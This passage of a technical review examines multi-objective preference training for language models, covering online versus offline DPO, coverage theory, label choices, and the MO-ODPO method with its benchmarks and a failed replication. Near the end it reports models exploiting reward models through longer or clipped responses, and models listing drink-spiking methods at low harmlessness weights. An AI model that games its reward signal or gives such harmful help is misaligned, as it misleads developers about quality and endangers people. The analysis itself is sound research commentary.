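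The toy problems that Agnihotri and colleagues use to motivate MOPO are a good test. In them, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. In the first problem, the parts of the rewards that depend on the response are $\sqrt{y} - y$ and $-y^2$. Both are concave, so weighted sums reach every trade-off even if the model must give a single response. The best response moves smoothly from 0 to 1/4 as the weight on the first objective rises.

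The second problem has rewards $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. Any weighted sum of these is convex in $y$, so the best fixed response is always 0 or 1. Excluding the responses in between is no loss, because choosing randomly between 0 and 1 can do better on both rewards. For example, at $x=0$, the response $y=0.5$ earns 0.25 and −0.41, while choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability earns 0.50 and −0.35 on average.

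In the toy experiments, DPO on a weighted reward misses most of the front, as expected, because a model trained at one weight occupies only one point. MOPO's solution also contains a weighted sum, $p + \lambda q$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives ordinary objective weights of $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$ and $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$, with a KL coefficient of $\frac{\tau}{1+\lambda}$. In the idealised problem, setting a lower bound is therefore another way of choosing the weights, and a weighted sum could reach any of the same trade-offs.

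The objection is stronger against real networks, which cannot represent every distribution. Averaging the parameters of two models does not average their response probabilities, so the argument from mixing fails for DPO soups. Agnihotri and colleagues prove this with a small network and three possible responses, where no average of the three single-objective solutions gives the best model for weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. They list MODPO among the affected methods, but MODPO trains a new model for each set of weights without averaging parameters. A developer with several MODPO models can also fill a dent in the Pareto front by randomly choosing which one answers each prompt.

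The objection applies most clearly to such a mixture, which may be a poor product. Suppose one model answers every dangerous question in full and another refuses every question. Alternating between them gives middling averages for helpfulness and harmlessness, but no user receives a careful, partly helpful answer. A lower bound on average harmlessness doesn't prevent this, since the mixture can satisfy it. If each response has to be acceptable on both objectives, the reward must be defined accordingly, for example as the lower of the response's two scores. The average of this reward is still linear in the model's probabilities, so the rest of the method can stay the same.

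## What sampling from the current model adds to DPO

MODPO, CPO and RACO all learn from pairs of responses that exist before training begins. As training changes the model, its responses resemble those pairs less and less, and the loss doesn't measure how good the new responses are. Online DPO samples responses from the current model and asks a labeller to compare them. This has benefits and limits even with a single objective.

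### Offline, iterative and online DPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) orders the variants of DPO by a single number, $s$. One copy of the model generates responses while another learns from them, and the generator receives the learner's latest parameters every $s$ updates.

| Variant | Generator refreshed | Source of the responses | Usual labeller |
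|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | Another model, or this one before training | People or a model, in advance |
| Iterative or semi-online | Every $s$ updates | A recent version of the model | A model, after each refresh |
| Online | Every update ($s=1$) | The current model | A model, at every step |

Offline responses can be sampled from the model that is about to be trained. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, samples several attempts at each task from its starting model, then pairs the two best with the two worst. This gives about 21,000 pairs without online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar compromise, in which developers generate one batch from the model before training and mix it with existing data. In both cases, the sampled responses match the model when training starts but may no longer match it by the end.

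One step of online DPO goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a fixed list.
2. Sample two responses from the current model $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$.
3. Ask the labeller which is better, which gives $y_w$ and $y_l$.
4. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on this pair, with the frozen reference model in its usual place, and update $\theta$.

The parameters now affect the loss both directly and by determining which responses are sampled. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, ignore the second effect and treat the sampled pair as fixed data when they compute the gradient. (This is a different group from the one behind CPO.) The update rule is therefore the same as in offline DPO, and only the data differ. A common variation, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the standard recipe, samples more than two responses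 and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

People are too slow to label new samples at every training step. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before their model's behaviour visibly changed, far more than one person could compare, so they used a large language model as the labeller. Other developers use a reward model.

### What a fixed dataset cannot rule out

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 49.95%, 49.95% and 0.1%. If developers sample pairs from the reference model, only one pair in 500 compares C with something else, so a small dataset may contain no such pair. If it contains none, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A model with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% then has the same loss as one with 6%, 4% and 90%, even if C is a terrible response.

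The RLHF objective would differ between these two models because it is computed on responses sampled from the trained model. C would earn a low reward, and the KL divergence from the reference model would be 0.02 for the first model and 5.9 for the second. DPO is derived from the same objective, but it applies the KL penalty only through the responses in the dataset.

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), used a three-response example of this kind to prove that offline DPO can fail without limit. Their analysis concerns coverage, the extent to which the training data include the responses a model may come to produce. For a model $\pi$, they measure it by the largest value of

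$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses. A large ratio means that the model often gives a response which the reference model almost never gives. To guarantee good performance, DPO needs a bound on this ratio for every possible model. RLHF needs one only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference, provided that the reward model's scores are themselves bounded. The second condition is weaker, because RLHF's penalty keeps the trained model inside that region.

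The proof covers RLHF with a separate reward model, so it does not directly establish that online DPO works. Song and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of fresh responses from that of fresh labels. Their method, HyPO, trains on offline pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the current model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44% to 51% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of online sampling therefore does not depend on labelling the new responses, though HyPO's win rate was below that of full online reinforcement learning.

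Online DPO deals with response C by adding it to the training data. If the model starts to produce C 90% of the time, 18% of its pairs compare C with A or B, and a competent labeller will reject C in each. If the model almost never produces C, the labeller rarely judges it, but users rarely see it either. However, an excellent response can also remain undiscovered if the model hardly ever produces it.

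Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed how coverage changes over several rounds of online DPO. Each round moves the model closer to the optimal one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter and teaches the model more. Let $C$ measure how poorly models as far from the optimum as the starting one may cover it, $R$ bound the distance between their parameters, and $\varepsilon$ be the error that developers will accept. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs needed are

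$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is a million pairs offline and about 46,000 online. Both methods need roughly $C$ pairs to make any progress, because the first batch comes from the same starting model. After that, the online method needs fewer pairs because it doesn't have to make up for poor coverage again with each increase in precision.

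These formulas assume a much simpler model than a neural network and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Kim and colleagues also showed that two rounds suffice if half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to cover every direction in which responses can differ. So fixed data are not inherently inferior, but such a distribution is hard to construct, and their method requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

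### How much online training gains in experiments

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that some earlier studies had found online training important, while others had found offline methods sufficient.

Guo and colleagues reported some of the largest gains. They trained PaLM 2-XS with online DPO, using the much larger PaLM 2-L as the labeller, and asked human raters to compare its responses with those of an offline DPO model. The online model won 64% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and lost 8%. On helpfulness it won 59% and lost 20%, and on harmlessness it won 60% and lost 4%. In the summarisation runs, the offline model's performance fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model kept improving.

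However, the offline model learned from human labels in an existing dataset, so the two models differed in labeller as well as sampling. When Guo and colleagues used smaller labellers, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro, fell from 82% with PaLM 2-L to 47% with the medium-sized PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Training on fresh responses with a weak labeller therefore worked less well than training on old responses with human labels.

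Lanchantin and colleagues removed this confound by using the same labeller throughout. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, where a program checks the final answer, and on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scores the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model supplied all the responses. The first two columns below show the percentage of maths problems answered correctly, and the other two show chat benchmark scores judged by GPT-4o.

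| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Offline DPO achieved only a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and just over half on Math500. But on the maths problems, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. This is consistent with the coverage argument, since a slightly outdated model still produces most of the responses that the current one does. Refreshing less often also lets developers generate many responses in parallel. On chat requests, an interval of 100 made training unstable, and Arena-Hard scores were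 noticeably lower at an interval of 10 than at 5. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the best interval may well be different for other models.

Online training has also done worse in some recent cases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small language model to label data for a larger one. Its method performed consistently better offline, because the offline responses resembled those the small model was trained on. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical analysis of how well the reward model and the language model can represent what they are meant to learn. It found that RLHF, offline DPO and online DPO can each perform best.

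The experiments support online sampling when the labeller can reliably judge the model's new responses. A developer with a weak labeller and a good set of human comparisons has much less reason to switch.

### Three kinds of label

A labeller that gives numerical scores can turn them into a preference label in several ways, and the choice determines what DPO is trying to achieve. Let $q$ be the probability that the label favours $y_1$ over $y_2$, and let $d$ be the log-ratio gap between them, which is the margin $d$ from the MODPO derivation with $y_1$ and $y_2$ in place of $y_w$ and $y_l$. The average DPO loss on this pair, and its slope, are

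$$\ell(d) = -q \log \sigma(\beta d) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\beta d), \qquad \ell'(d) = \beta\big(\sigma(\beta d) - q\big).$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when $\sigma(\beta d) = q$.

Suppose $y_1$ scores 0.8, $y_2$ scores 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(0.3)$, about 57%.

| Kind of label | Value of $q$ | Best log-ratio gap |
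|---|---|---|
| Always the higher-scoring response | 1 | None (the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows) |
| Sampled from Bradley-Terry | 0.57 on average | 3 |
| The probability itself | 0.57 | 3 |

A gap of 3 means that the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ are about 20 times what they were in the reference model. This is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, where the gap equals the score difference divided by $\beta$, or $0.3/0.1$. With an always-higher label, the loss falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.55 at a gap of 3 and 0.05 at a gap of 30, without ever reaching a minimum. At a gap of 3, the other labels would on average stop changing the model, but with this one the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is still 85% of its initial size.

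Always labelling the higher-scoring response as preferred also discards the size of the score difference. A response that scores 0.80 gets the same label when paired with one that scores 0.79 as when paired with one that scores 0.10.

Sampled labels and probability labels have the same optimum, but sampled labels are noisier. At a gap of 3, a probability label leaves the model unchanged, while each sampled label still moves it one way or the other, and these movements cancel only over many pairs. The noise can be considerable when scores lie between 0 and 1, because sampled labels favour the better response only 73% of the time even at the largest possible score difference. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores directly when a reward model is available, and prove that methods that do so converge faster.

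One such method, REBEL, uses score differences instead of preference labels. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) describes how REBEL samples two responses from the current model and uses a squared error to fit the change in their log-ratio gap to the difference in their scores. The size of the difference therefore matters, just as it does with a probability label.

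The convergence proof from Kim and colleagues assumes labels sampled from a Bradley-Terry model, but the common practice is to always prefer the higher-scoring response, as Lanchantin and colleagues do and as Gupta and colleagues do in MO-ODPO. The coverage argument still applies under this practice, but the guarantee of reaching the KL-regularised optimum does not.

### What limits drift in practice

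With always-higher labels, the gap stays finite mainly because training stops. Developers train for a limited time and usually keep the version that does best on held-out prompts. The gradient of the loss also shrinks as the gap grows, though slowly when $\beta = 0.1$. Similar pairs with opposite labels can also limit the gap, since the network cannot adjust its response to each prompt separately.

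Online sampling also slows learning as the model comes to favour one response. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each 50%, half of all pairs initially contain both. This falls to 9% when the gap between their log-probabilities reaches 3, and to about one pair in 11,000 when it reaches 10. The other pairs contain the same response twice, so the model learns nothing from them. This is a weak safeguard, because learning slows substantially only once the model has almost stopped giving one of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues observed a related loss of variety on maths problems, where the model's uncertainty about the next word fell sharply in all their online and semi-online runs. They could not tell whether it also fell in offline runs, because they measured it on responses from the generator, which stayed fixed in those runs.

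A finite optimum can also be too extreme to be very useful. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in MO-ODPO, the gap in the example above would be 30 instead of 3, which makes the less-favoured response practically impossible. Stopping early matters at that setting whichever label the developer chooses.

Researchers disagree about whether to update the reference model during training. Kim and colleagues advise against it because each new round then applies the full effect of the reward again. If every round were solved exactly, ten rounds would give a reward gap of 3 between two responses the effect of a gap of 30, and the model would eventually give only the highest-scoring response. But in the maths runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeping the reference model fixed increased the risk that responses would suddenly become very short and accuracy would fall. The two findings are compatible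 if updating becomes harmful only after many rounds. Giving only one response also matters less on maths problems, where repeating the same correct answer does little harm. For open-ended chat, an explicit KL penalty on responses sampled from the current model, as in HyPO, limits drift more directly.

### What online sampling leaves unchanged

Online DPO improves coverage of responses by sampling new ones, but it uses the same prompts, so it still needs a broad set of them. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model online using only chat requests, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together raised it to 57.3% and also improved the chat scores.

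The labeller's errors also remain, and online sampling can make them matter more. A reward model usually learns from a fixed dataset, so it has the same coverage problem that online DPO was meant to solve for the language model. Guo and colleagues found that online DPO labelled by a reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO labelled by PaLM 2-L. Training can also exploit a labeller's errors. For example, responses in the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues grew longer because the reward model favoured length.

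Sampling fresh responses does not change whose preferences the labels represent. When Guo and colleagues told their labeller, PaLM 2-L, to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", the trained model's average response shrank from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40, and its quality score from human raters fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5. Users who wanted fuller answers would have been worse off, even though the model was learning from fresh responses. Sahu and Wells link shifts in users' preferences to where people live and who they are. Online DPO cannot correct for such shifts unless someone changes the labeller.

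## Multi-objective online DPO: the algorithm and its results

MO-ODPO extends online DPO by putting objective weights in the prompt and using the same weights to choose which of two sampled responses to label "preferred". Gupta and colleagues describe it as the first use of online DPO for several objectives. Training produces a single model, and users can change its trade-off between objectives by editing the weights in the prompt.

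### One training step

Developers need a starting model, a list of prompts and one trained reward model per objective. For each prompt $x$, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw objective weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and round them to one decimal place. The parameter $\alpha$ controls whether extreme or balanced weights come up more often, and $\alpha = 1$ makes all combinations equally likely.
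2. Put the weights in front of the prompt as a short instruction, such as "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3". Call the extended prompt $x'$.
3. Sample two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current model, given $x'$.
4. Score both responses on every objective. The reward models see the original prompt $x$, without the weights.
5. Compute each response's weighted sum, $r_w(x, y_i)$.
6. Label the response with the higher sum $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.
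7. Update the model with the ordinary DPO loss on this pair, using $x'$ as the prompt.

Leaving the weights out of the reward models' input keeps their scores comparable. These models are trained on ordinary prompts, so a line of numbers before the question could shift their scores for reasons unrelated to the response.

The reference model was not trained on such prefixes either. Gupta and colleagues computed its probabilities with and without the prefix, and their results did not change. Their small $\beta$ of 0.01 may explain this. Even if removing the prefix changed the gap between the two log-probabilities by 10, the quantity inside $\sigma$ would change by only 0.1.

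### How the weights decide the label

Suppose the model produces two responses to the same prompt. Response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted sum for A | Weighted sum for B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | B |
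| 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | B |

The label switches where the two sums are equal. If A leads by $a$ on helpfulness and B leads by $b$ on harmlessness, this happens at a helpfulness weight of

$$w^* = \frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{0.6}{0.3+0.6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Response A scores higher at four of the eleven possible weightings, and response B at the other seven. Because MO-ODPO always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, A's lead of 0.03 at a weight of 0.7 counts as much as its lead of 0.30 at 1.0.

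This switch teaches the model to adjust its responses to the weights. When the prefix sets the helpfulness weight to 0.7, training raises the probability of responses like A, and when it sets the weight to 0.6, training raises the probability of responses like B. As in offline training, only pairs on which the objectives conflict teach the model about the trade-off. Each prompt appears only once per pass through the data, with one set of weights, so the model has to learn what the weights mean from many different prompts rather than by comparing all eleven settings on one.

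Mismatched reward scales would move the switch. If the harmlessness model's scores were ten times smaller, so that A and B received 0.03 and 0.09, the switch would fall from 2/3 to 1/6, and A would win at nine of the eleven weightings. Lee and colleagues point out that developers must know each reward model's range beforehand to do the rescaling that prevents this.

### Conditioning by prompt or merging parameters

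The main alternative to putting weights in the prompt is to put them in the parameters. Rewarded Soups, the best-known method of this kind, averages single-objective specialists as DPO soups does, but trains them by reinforcement learning. If $\theta^{(k)}$ are the parameters of the specialist for objective $k$, the model for a given user has the parameters

$$\theta(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \theta^{(k)}.$$

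The specialists must share an architecture and starting parameters. If they then receive modest further training, they can often be averaged like this and still work.

Merging is more expensive at the time of use. The service has to keep a copy of the model for each objective, and whenever a query comes with new weights it must build a new set of parameters. Gupta and colleagues argue that this becomes costly as objectives multiply and users ask for finer settings, even if the specialists differ only in small add-on matrices. With a prompt prefix, a single set of parameters serves everybody, and the extra cost is a few tokens per query. (The argument is weaker for a product with a handful of presets, since its developers could merge those in advance.)

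Merging has an advantage at the extremes. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gets the helpfulness specialist itself, which was trained only on that objective, whereas MO-ODPO divides its training among all the weight settings. With two objectives and $\alpha = 1$, about 5% of the draws round to the weights (1, 0). Over two passes through the data, MO-ODPO therefore gets about a tenth of a pass of training at exactly these weights, while the specialist gets a full pass.

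On mixed objectives, the advantage shifts to MO-ODPO, which trains on them directly. The averaged parameters were never trained on any mixed objective, so whether they work well depends on chance and the geometry of the parameter space.

A prompt prefix can also fail because the model ignores it, which cannot happen with merged parameters. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is a greater danger with long prompts, where more text besides the prefix influences the response. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in the prompt "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

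### Cost and data needs

Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with four baselines. Two are existing methods, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context. ODPO Soups merges specialists as Rewarded Soups does, but trains each of them with online DPO. P-MORL uses the same prefix as MO-ODPO and trains by reinforcement learning. (The original P-MORL could only switch each objective on or off, so they replaced its binary settings with decimal weights.)

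Four of the five methods form a neat design, with two ways of training and two places to put the weights:

| | Merged parameters | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarded Soups | P-MORL |
| Online DPO | ODPO Soups | MO-ODPO |

Comparing MO-ODPO with P-MORL isolates the effect of the training method, and comparing it with ODPO Soups isolates the effect of the prompt.

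The researchers set the amount of training so that all five methods would need similar computation. One pass through the data took about 4.4 hours with reinforcement learning, 5.2 hours with MO-ODPO and 0.8 hours with supervised fine-tuning. The totals below are based on these figures and the assumption that an ODPO specialist takes as long per pass as MO-ODPO.

| Method | Models to keep | Training | Approximate hours | Special requirement |
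|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-ODPO | 1 | 2 passes | 10.4 | Known reward ranges |
| P-MORL | 1 | 2 passes | 8.8 | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 1 per objective | 1 pass per objective | 8.8 | Specialists with a common starting point |
| ODPO Soups | 1 per objective | 1 pass per objective | 10.4 | Specialists with a common starting point |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 10 passes of fine-tuning | 8.0, plus sampling | A rule that turns weights into target rewards |

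So MO-ODPO had about 18% more training time than the two reinforcement-learning baselines. That is close enough for a fair comparison, but MO-ODPO doesn't save training time over them. It does save computation compared with methods that need a new model for every weighting. With weights set to one decimal place, there are 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues measured a similar saving on a different benchmark, where training eleven reinforcement-learning models, one per weighting, took 102 GPU hours, while Rewarded Soups took 19 and Rewards-in-Context 20. They give no figure for MO-ODPO.

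MO-ODPO can use preference datasets as they are, even though they usually cover one objective each, with different prompts and responses. It trains a separate reward model on each dataset, and then needs only prompts to train the language model. CPO, by contrast, requires a score on every objective for each response in its training data. The baselines in this comparison all use the same reward models as MO-ODPO, so its data requirements give it no particular advantage over them.

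### The benchmarks and the Pareto fronts

Gupta and colleagues used two benchmarks with two objectives each. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic-HH, which consists of dialogues between people and an assistant. In the TL;DR benchmark, the task is to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scores overall summary quality, and the other, a natural language inference (NLI) model, checks whether the summary's claims follow from the post.

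The objectives conflict on both benchmarks. On one, refusals are harmless but uninformative. On the other, summarisation, the quality model scores comprehensive summaries higher, while the NLI model scores short ones higher, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

They trained language models of two sizes, PaLM 2 XS and the smaller PaLM 2 XXS, starting from versions that already followed instructions. All the reward models were XS. After training, they sampled responses to held-out prompts at eleven weightings, from (0.0, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.0), and plotted the average scores.

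One front Pareto-dominates another if, for every point on the other front, it has a point at least as good on both objectives and better on one. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, P-MORL and Rewards-in-Context on both benchmarks and at both model sizes. Its points were also spaced more evenly than P-MORL's, and equal changes in the weights had roughly equal effects. Since P-MORL uses the same prefix and rewards, these results are fairly direct evidence that online DPO made better use of them than reinforcement learning did.

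MO-ODPO did not dominate ODPO Soups, because ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each single objective and had a very wide front. But each ODPO Soups specialist did badly on the objective it was not trained for. As a hypothetical example, suppose the soups run from (0.95, 0.10) through (0.50, 0.50) to (0.10, 0.95), while MO-ODPO runs from (0.85, 0.35) through (0.65, 0.65) to (0.35, 0.85). MO-ODPO offers the better compromise, but the helpfulness specialist is better for a user who cares only about helpfulness.

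In their abstract, Gupta and colleagues write that MO-ODPO dominates "existing baselines". This is accurate only if ODPO Soups does not count as an existing method. The evidence for putting the weights in the prompt is therefore more mixed than the evidence for online DPO. Putting them there gives better compromises and needs fewer resources to use, but the peak scores are somewhat lower. Gupta and colleagues published the fronts only as plots, with no table of scores or hypervolumes, so it is hard to tell how large any of these differences are.

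A separate test compared MO-ODPO with specialist models, each trained for one pass at a single fixed weighting. Each comparison method had five specialists, with helpfulness (or NLI) weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so each set took 2.5 times as much training as MO-ODPO. MO-ODPO roughly matched the specialists trained with online DPO and dominated those trained with reinforcement learning. On Anthropic-HH, where $\alpha$ was 1, MO-ODPO received only about a fifth of a pass at the weights (0.5, 0.5), so much of what it learned at one setting must have carried over to others.

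The specialists trained with MODPO, the offline method from Zhou and colleagues, had a strong front on Anthropic-HH but a poor one on TL;DR. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the preference data behind the two TL;DR reward models were too dissimilar. Offline training has to learn from the fixed responses in that data, whereas MO-ODPO generates its own responses and needs the reward models only to score them.

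### How the fronts changed during training

On TL;DR, Gupta and colleagues also plotted the fronts after one, two and three passes through the data. After one pass, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than Rewards-in-Context, but its eleven points lay close together until further training spread them out. The Rewards-in-Context front was well spread early on but then stopped improving. They report a similar pattern on Anthropic-HH.

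The order of events makes sense for MO-ODPO because many early pairs probably contain one response that is better on both objectives, and training on these pairs improves the model at every weighting. Once the obvious faults are gone, more pairs involve a trade-off between the objectives, and the model can learn what the prefix means only from those pairs. Developers who stop after one pass could therefore get a good model that barely responds to the objective weights.

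Rewards-in-Context imitates responses with known scores, so it behaves differently for different targets from the start. But fine-tuning on selected samples only makes the model more likely to repeat what it can already do, which may be why the method levelled off.

### Checks that do not rely on the training rewards

For the XS models, Gupta and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each baseline.

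For each prompt, Gemini compared the two methods on helpfulness at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and on harmlessness at (0.2, 0.8). It judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. A method won the prompt if it was better on one criterion and at least tied on the other. If each method was better on one criterion, neither won. On TL;DR, the two criteria were conciseness and overall summary quality.

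MO-ODPO's win rate was a modest 3 to 15% higher than that of the baselines, with larger margins on Anthropic-HH than on TL;DR. Its win rate was lowest against P-MORL, the other method that puts the weights in the prompt. This suggests that the choice between prompting and merging mattered more than the training method, which is a slightly different conclusion from the one the Pareto fronts support. The settings may partly explain the difference, because soups are strongest at extreme weights and Gemini judged no responses generated at those weights.

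The comparison has two further gaps. The NLI reward is supposed to measure factual consistency, but Gemini was asked which summary was more concise. A short summary with an invented detail could win, so the test provides little evidence about whether MO-ODPO's summaries are more accurate. On Anthropic-HH, Gemini judged only the quality with the larger weight at each setting, so a dangerous answer could win on helpfulness alone at the high-helpfulness setting.

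In one published example, a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, MO-ODPO advised against it and explained the risks, while P-MORL and Rewards-in-Context described how to prepare a false CV. At 0.2, all three refused, and MO-ODPO mentioned the legal consequences. But when another user asked how to spike someone's drink, all three models listed methods at the 0.8 setting, and MO-ODPO added only that doing so was dangerous and potentially criminal. A harmlessness weight of 0.2 evidently does not rule out seriously harmful answers. A developer who lets the public set the weights would need a separate safeguard, or at least a minimum weight on harmlessness.

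The summaries also showed signs of reward exploitation. When the NLI weight was high, P-MORL added a "The post is about" sentence to most of its summaries, while MO-ODPO wrote in clipped, informal fragments. Gupta and colleagues consider the clipped style "likely desired", but MO-ODPO could just as well have learned it because the NLI model happens to reward it.

Part of MO-ODPO's lead comes from its responses being longer on average. Reward models often favour longer responses, so Gupta and colleagues redrew the fronts after subtracting 0.002 from the reward for every token, or 0.1 for every 50 tokens. The fronts were then much closer together, but MO-ODPO still outperformed all the other methods.

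They also adjusted the fronts for how far each model had drifted from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. MO-ODPO stayed ahead even of Rewards-in-Context, which received no adjustment. P-MORL, however, fell behind Rewarded Soups. (The printed formula adds the divergence to the reward. This looks like a misprint, since it would reward drift.)

### What "robust" rests on

The claim of robustness rests only on similar results across two tasks and two model sizes, with no added label noise or preference shift. Gupta and colleagues also used only two objectives at a time. With three, the model would have to learn 66 weightings instead of 11, and two passes of training might not be enough to produce a well-spread Pareto front.

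Every result also comes from a single training run, and results for this type of model can vary considerably between runs. When Lee and colleagues trained Rewards-in-Context five times, the standard deviation of its hypervolume was about 3% of the mean for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 11% for humour and helpfulness. A narrow lead could therefore be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the same ranking on two benchmarks and at two model sizes, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one gap.

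Good results also depended on tuning. Gupta and colleagues searched over two learning rates, two values of $\beta$ and five values of $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ was 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR, and a bad choice could make the front collapse. A developer with a new task should expect to repeat at least part of this search.

### Later comparisons and an attempt at replication

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a successful replication of MO-ODPO. Later papers mostly cite the method without running it, or leave it out. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), for example, lists it among methods for steerable models.

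He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also train a single model with the weights in its prompt, but they leave MO-ODPO out of their table of comparable methods. Their method, MOC, uses reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted reward. Unlike MO-ODPO, it also tries to keep the average scores close to the weights themselves, so a user who enters (0.7, 0.3) is asking for scores near 0.7 and 0.3. This ties the outcome more closely to the request; the looser link in MO-ODPO is a weakness that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. However, MOC would count scores of 0.9 and 0.8 as a deviation from that request, even though they are better on both objectives.

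In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that users can choose sensible weights, and train a small network to predict suitable ones from the prompt. Their review of earlier work does not mention MO-ODPO. Such a network could in principle supply the weights for MO-ODPO too, but nobody seems to have tried this.

The only known attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO failed. Lee and colleagues had no runnable code, so they wrote their own version, keeping the DPO loss, online sampling, prompt template and reward rescaling. They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the parameters. On the BeaverTails dataset, they tried two pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, and searched over learning rates, $\beta$ and $\alpha$. The fronts stayed collapsed, with nearly the same average scores at every weighting.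 Training for four passes raised the scores a little but did not spread them out.

They attribute the collapse to their setting rather than to the method. They note that the original experiments trained for longer, with a larger model and without LoRA. They conclude that the spread of the front depends mainly on how steerable the model is before training. If its responses to a prompt hardly differ in helpfulness or harmlessness, no choice of weights changes the label.

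This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Google did not publish the sizes of the PaLM 2 models, and Gupta and colleagues obtained a good front with their smaller one too. Conflicting pairs do not seem to have been scarce either. When Lee and colleagues scored responses from their starting model on BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked only 26% of pairs the same way. If that also holds for two responses to the same prompt, the weights could have changed the label on most pairs.

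Moreover, their own method, MAESTRO, produced a wide front from the same Llama model, also with LoRA and with weights in the prompt, so the model was able to learn to respond to the weights. MAESTRO differs from MO-ODPO in several ways that might matter. It trains by reinforcement learning, which accounts for the size of the rewards, and it chooses its training weights adaptively. Its prompt also describes each objective in words, and without that description its front covered less of the extremes. MO-ODPO's prefix contains only names and numbers, which may be enough only for a model that already follows instructions well.

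Repeating the experiment with an open instruction-tuned model and training all its parameters would show whether the method needs a better starting point. So far, the evidence that MO-ODPO produces a well-spread front comes from one group, using models that outsiders cannot retrain.

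## Which trade-offs to train on, and how the worst-served one fares

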